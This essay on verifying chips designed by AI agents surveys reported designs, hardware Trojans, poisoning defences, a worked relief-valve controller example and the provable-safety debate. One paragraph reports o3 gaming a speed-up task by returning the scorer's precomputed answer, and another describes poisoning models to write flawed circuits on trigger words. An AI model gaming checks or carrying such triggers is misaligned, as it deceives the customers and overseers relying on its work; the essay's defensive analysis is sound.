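Hsu, in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, produced a similar but simpler processor on one workstation, with public models and $9.80 of usage. The checks were weaker than the word "verified" suggests. Hsu's first processor ran 40 standard test programs, and the agent compared the number of instructions the processor executed with Spike's count. The counts always differed by 4,991, which Hsu attributes to the way Spike communicates with its host. Hsu concludes that both executed the same sequence of instructions, but different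 sequences can have the same length. The test programs check their own results, so they would probably still have caught an ordinary error. Hsu acknowledges that nobody ran a formal equivalence check between the RTL and the final netlist, which a customer could easily add.

In *Design Conductor 2.0* (May 2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin reported four more designs by a newer version of their agent. They prepared all four for FPGAs and one for ASAP7 as well.

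| Circuit | Reference | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption core | Standard cryptography library | Published test cases and about 100,000 random ones |
| Floating-point adder | Standard numerical library | 918,000 |
| Network switch that can add up numbers from several packets | The agent's own tests, based on detailed instructions | About 23,000 packets |
| Accelerator for language models | Software version of the same algorithm, with data from a real model | One run through all 36 layers of the model, on a very short text |

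These are sensible tests for honest mistakes. But the adder takes two 32-bit numbers, so 918,000 tests cover only about one pair in 20 trillion. An equivalence proof could cover every pair, as chip companies' proofs of arithmetic circuits do.

The switch shows how much a search for hidden functions depends on the specification. The customer wanted it to treat packets containing a certain 32-bit value differently, and a Trojan's trigger would look just the same. If the agent had added a second such value on its own, a test with 23,000 packets of random values would have had about a 1 in 190,000 chance of including it. FANCI should flag the comparators for both values, but a reviewer would need the customer's instructions to tell which one belongs.

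The accelerator rounds numbers more coarsely than the software it imitates, so their results differed slightly even when nothing was wrong. The agent traced each difference to its cause. Most came from reasonable compromises between accuracy and cost, but one came from a faulty formula in the circuit that calculates exponentials. A test that accepted small differences might have missed this error.

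Krishna and colleagues say that human review is now the main bottleneck. The only remedy they have found is for people to think through the main constraints before the agent starts.

### Circuits that reached silicon

The first manufactured AI-designed chips are older than VerCore. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*, a 2023 paper, describes a RISC-V processor that software generated from examples of inputs and outputs in under five hours. The manufactured chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel 80486SX. Running an operating system is a demanding test for accidental errors, since a single wrong instruction can crash the system, but it can miss rare ones.

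In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a smaller change that is much easier to check. Its system AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them, found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a TPU, Google's AI chip. Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked without them and included the change in an upcoming TPU. The original circuit served as a golden reference, so an equivalence checker could determine whether the new circuit matched it for every input. The gain was modest, because Google's synthesis tools had independently found the same saving.

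Engineers can confirm the metal structures in an AI-designed radio chip without understanding why they have their shapes. In 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton described machine-learning software that designs these structures, which guide radio waves on the chip. The shapes look almost random, and Sengupta has said that people can't really understand them. There is no RTL to compare them with, so engineers simulate the electromagnetic fields and then measure the finished circuit. Measurements across the relevant frequencies show nearly everything a metal structure does, because it has no registers or transistors and so can't contain a circuit that stays dormant until triggered. The amplifier transistors around it still need separate checks.

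Other AI systems have designed parts of chips. *AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* (2025) describes an agent that laid out the ring of 48 electrical contacts around a 28 nm chip whose core people had designed. The chip was one millimetre square, and measurements after manufacture confirmed that it worked. *From Prompts to Silicon* (October 2026) reports that students used a language model to write RTL, and that eleven designs were sent for manufacture. Mentors and professional engineers finished nine of them. Whether each revision was accepted depended on simulators, timing analysis and layout checks, not on the model's claims about its work. However, layout checks can't detect a Trojan in the RTL.

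The largest claim about an AI's independence concerns Redwood, a chip for running AI models. In August 2026 Architect Labs announced that two people had written its specification and that an AI system had done the rest of the design in under two weeks. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (2026), the AI also wrote the test environment and the formal checks. The tests covered more than 95% of the code in every block, and the company says it found no bugs when moving the design to an FPGA. Coverage measures how much of the code the tests ran, not whether they would have detected a wrong result. Redwood has so far run only on an FPGA, but the company is preparing a version for TSMC to manufacture, according to a Russian report, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026).

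OpenAI's Jalapeño is probably the strongest example in silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says that AI helped the company's team go from initial design to the foundry in nine months, partly by improving the arithmetic circuits. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the matrix multiplication unit takes up 10% less area than a human baseline. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that engineers checked what the models wrote and that Broadcom was mainly responsible for the physical design and manufacture. The first chips came back in May 2026 and have since run several large language models, which is good evidence that the design works. However, OpenAI doesn't appear to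 have published any independent examination of the RTL or the silicon, and speed tests can't show whether a chip has a hidden function.

### What an AI designer changes

Human designers can also make mistakes or hide something, and most checks work equally well whoever designed the circuit. But an AI can more easily produce both a design and the evidence for it. Chip companies usually have different people design and verify a chip, and *ChipBench* (2026) cites a survey in which they employed one to five verification engineers for every designer. With Redwood, one company's AI system did both jobs. If it misread the specification, its tests could contain the same mistake and pass.

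An agent may also try to pass a test without doing the task. In 2025 the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, and the model instead found and returned the answer that the scoring software had already computed. A hardware agent that could edit its own comparison with Spike could cheat in a similar way. The customer should therefore own the reference, the comparison software and the computer they run on.

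One model may also serve many companies. Downing (2026), in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, reports that Synopsys plans to make its platform of chip-design agents generally available by the end of the year. An attacker relying on bribery would have to find a willing engineer at each of ten companies, whereas altering one widely used model could affect all ten. The altered model could also undermine a vote among chips from different suppliers and any review in which the model reads its own design.

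Someone could also plant examples in a model's training data that make it write flawed circuits when a request contains certain words. Yang, Hu and colleagues (*Semantic Consensus Decoding*, 2026) developed a defence for users who can't inspect that data. A small second model reduces each request to what determines the circuit's behaviour. From "a clean, efficient 8-bit counter", for example, it would keep only "8-bit counter". As the main model writes the code, the defence compares the words that model would choose for the full request with those it would choose for the short one, and suppresses choices that depend heavily on the removed words. In tests on three models, the average success rate of three attacks fell from 89% to 2.2% on one set of tasks and 1.4% on another.

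These are good results against known attacks, but the three models were small, at about seven billion parameters each. The defence assumes that the attacker's words don't describe the circuit's function, and an attacker who knows about the defence could try to choose words that do. The defence also requires control over how the model picks each word, which commercial services often don't give their customers. A customer who proves the finished circuit correct doesn't need to know whether the model was poisoned.

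An AI designer has some advantages for verification too. It can keep a complete record of its work. Because its labour is cheap, a customer can also ask for a second design from another model, and can insist on a simpler circuit that is easier to check or a formal proof with every block.

### A valve controller from an untrusted AI

Suppose a factory needs a chip to control a relief valve on a gas tank, and an untrusted AI supplies the RTL, the tests and the layout. The chip's clock ticks 1,000 times per second. A sensor sends pressure readings from 0 to 4,095. The valve must open at a reading of 3,000 or more and close again only at 2,800 or less. It must also open if ten ticks pass without a reading, or while an operator presses a button.

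**Specification.** The factory's safety engineer writes these rules as a formula. Let v be 1 if the valve is open, b be 1 if somebody is pressing the button, and m be 1 if ten ticks have passed without a reading. Let h be 1 if a reading of at least 3,000 has just arrived, and l be 1 if a reading of at most 2,800 has just arrived. With + for OR, the valve's next state is

v′ = b + m + h + v(not l).

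A second engineer reviews the formula and can easily confirm that a high reading always opens the valve, because v′ is 1 whenever h is 1. The rules themselves may still be wrong. For example, if the sensor gets stuck at 2,500, a controller that follows them perfectly will keep the valve shut while the pressure rises. No later check will find this omission, because they all rely on the formula being correct.

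**RTL.** The factory's verification engineer ignores the AI's tests, writes the formula and a small counter for missed readings in Verilog, and compares the result with the AI's RTL. Each circuit needs only five one-bit registers, one for the valve and four for the counter, so the two circuits together have at most 2^10 pairs of states. There are 14 input bits: 12 for the reading, one to signal that it has arrived, and one for the button. This gives at most about 17 million combinations of states and inputs. An ordinary computer can start from reset and check every combination the circuits can reach, which proves that they always agree if it finds no mismatch.

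Suppose the AI had added a Trojan that keeps the valve shut after four particular readings in a row. There are 2^48 such sequences, so random readings at 1,000 per second would take nearly 9,000 years on average to trigger it. The proof would find it quickly, because the Trojan has to store how much of the sequence has arrived, either in extra registers or in the five counter values that the rules never use, and the search would reach those states as it tried every input. The remaining doubt is about the checking software, and the engineer can reduce it by repeating the proof with an unrelated tool.

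The engineer generates the netlist with the factory's own synthesis tool, then uses an equivalence checker from a different supplier to establish that the gates do what the RTL does. The circuit needs perhaps a hundred cells, so a patient person can also read the netlist. Test mode requires a separate proof, because someone with access to the scan chain could otherwise shut the valve. The engineer can require the circuit to hold the valve open whenever test mode is on, and prove that it does.

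A layout engineer uses the factory's software to recover a netlist from the AI's layout and compare it with the approved one. The engineer also checks the layout against the factory's manufacturing rules. These checks should catch any added gate or misplaced wire. They don't show that the library's cell drawings are sound or that every wire is wide enough to last.

Slow signals hardly matter here, since they need only a few nanoseconds and have a millisecond to arrive. But a signal that reaches a register too early causes an error at any clock speed, so the engineer still has to check the timing. An even simpler option is to discard the AI's layout and let the factory's own software draw a new one, which takes almost no effort for a circuit this small.

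The factory chooses an old 130 nm process and a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Its test laboratory can load all 2^19 = 524,288 combinations of the five registers and 14 input bits through the scan chain, which would be impossible for a larger chip. At ten clock ticks per combination and ten million ticks per second, this takes about half a second per chip. The test would reveal any permanent change to the visible logic, including a wrong dopant that fixes a signal at 0 or 1.

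The foundry could still have added registers that aren't in the scan chain. A trigger that recognises four 12-bit readings takes about 44 simple gates, nearly half as many cells as the whole controller, so an infrared picture should show them. The laboratory also examines a random sample under an electron microscope. Imaging one square millimetre takes about 16 hours at the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved with their 90 nm chip. An analog trigger would be harder to see in the infrared picture. The foundry could also have altered its recipe so that the chips wear out early, which the laboratory can partly check by ageing some chips in an oven.

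At installation, a technician checks the chip's markings, the wiring and the sensor, and seals the case. Because somebody could still swap the chip later, the factory also fits a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at a somewhat higher pressure and uses no electronics. With this valve in place, a faulty controller can at worst let the pressure climb to the spring's setting or release gas when it shouldn't.

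### Where this fails for a large AI accelerator

For comparison, TSMC makes OpenAI's Jalapeño chip in a 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. Tom's Hardware reports that the chip is about as large as TSMC's equipment can expose at once.

The first step fails because nobody can write a formula that covers everything such a chip should do. OpenAI's engineers didn't even begin with a complete specification. According to ServeTheHome, they developed it as they measured and changed the design, and they made major changes until the day they froze the RTL. This is a reasonable way to build a fast chip, but it leaves a verifier with no fixed reference to check the chip against.

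Engineers can prove that individual blocks, such as multipliers, are correct and state rules for the connections between them. A proof about the whole chip for every sequence of inputs is out of reach, because the chip has millions of registers and exchanges data with large external memories. People or the AI would have to write most of the tests. The customer can evaluate the AI's tests by planting errors in a copy of the design and counting how many the tests catch. This count is a fair guide to how well the tests find ordinary bugs, but not to how well they find a trigger that the AI chose itself.

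Comparing the RTL with the netlist, and the netlist with the layout, works much better, even on very large designs. An AI can make this harder if it keeps restructuring the circuit. For instance, Krishna and colleagues' agent built its encryption core in two quite different ways for the FPGA and for ASAP7, so tests of one version don't verify the other. OpenAI's engineers wrote some components in XLS, a higher-level language that software translates into Verilog, which adds another translation to check.

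The chip can hardly be compared with its layout at all. Inspection under an ordinary electron microscope would take years, and no public study has compared every cell of a chip this advanced with its layout. An infrared picture can't show the individual gates, and the package also contains stacks of memory. A scan test can try only a tiny share of the possible states. Even a successful inspection might soon be out of date. OpenAI has already made a second version of the silicon that delivers up to 25% more performance per watt, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, and a verifier would have to inspect that version too.

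Unlike the valve controller, a large accelerator also handles secrets, such as users' conversations and the company's own models. A Trojan could do serious damage by leaking them, even if the chip never gave a wrong answer. Checking matrix multiplications with random numbers works on chips of any size, but it won't detect a leak.

Someone who only uses the accelerator over the internet can do almost none of these checks. They have neither the design files nor the chip, so they have to rely on the company or on an inspector the company lets in.

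### Do proofs apply to physical machines?

In a 2023 paper on provably safe systems, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only reliable way to control very capable AI, because even a system far more intelligent than its users can't do something mathematically impossible. An untrusted AI can search for the proofs, and a small, trusted program can check them. They also proposed chips that would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeyed certain rules, and sensors that would erase the chip's keys if anyone tampered with it.

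Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that a proof is about symbols, and that it applies to a machine only if a model describes the machine accurately and measurements confirm that the machine fits the model. He thinks neither is achievable for the threats people most want to rule out, because those depend on things like biology and human behaviour. He also points out that anyone can check a proof about software if it is sent with the file, while checking a claim about somebody else's machine requires repeated inspections, because the machine may change.

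In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip could change bits in neighbouring rows. This happened in 110 of the 129 modules they tested. A proof that a program never alters another program's data could be correct and still not hold on those modules, because it would be based on a model in which bits change only when a program writes to them.

One reply is that engineers can build machines that are easy to model. A digital circuit treats a wide range of voltages as 1 and another as 0, so small disturbances disappear at the next gate and a simple model of 0s and 1s predicts its behaviour extremely well. The valve controller is even easier to model because it has a slow clock, very few states and an old manufacturing process. Engineers also only need to model a tank, a sensor and a valve, rather than human society.

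This reply is convincing for random disturbances but weaker against an attacker, who will look for whatever the model leaves out. Attacks that use dopant changes or power leaks rely on such omissions. Engineers can add each newly discovered effect to their models, but they can't prove that they have included them all.

Other supporters accept Dickson's premise but disagree with him about how much follows from it. Earlier in 2024, a group led by David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, which included Tegmark and Omohundro, had proposed that every guarantee should refer to an explicit model of the world. The model could include probabilities, and people could examine and test it. Nora Ammann, replying to critics in 2025, argued that the approach's supporters had never promised certainty about the world itself. Engineers already certify aircraft using models they know are imperfect, and critics can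 at least see which assumption to attack when the model is written down.

For chips, that is a fair defence of using proofs, but it loses much of the original argument's appeal. Even if the factory has proved everything about its valve controller's design, inspecting 299 chips without finding a Trojan makes it only 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of a large batch contain one. The factory could lower that 1% only by inspecting more chips, not by improving its proof about the design.

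The tamper sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro propose have the same limitation. A proof can show that the circuit erases its keys whenever a sensor signals an intrusion, but someone has to test real samples to learn whether the sensor detects a fine drill or a laser. An attacker may later use a tool that nobody tested.
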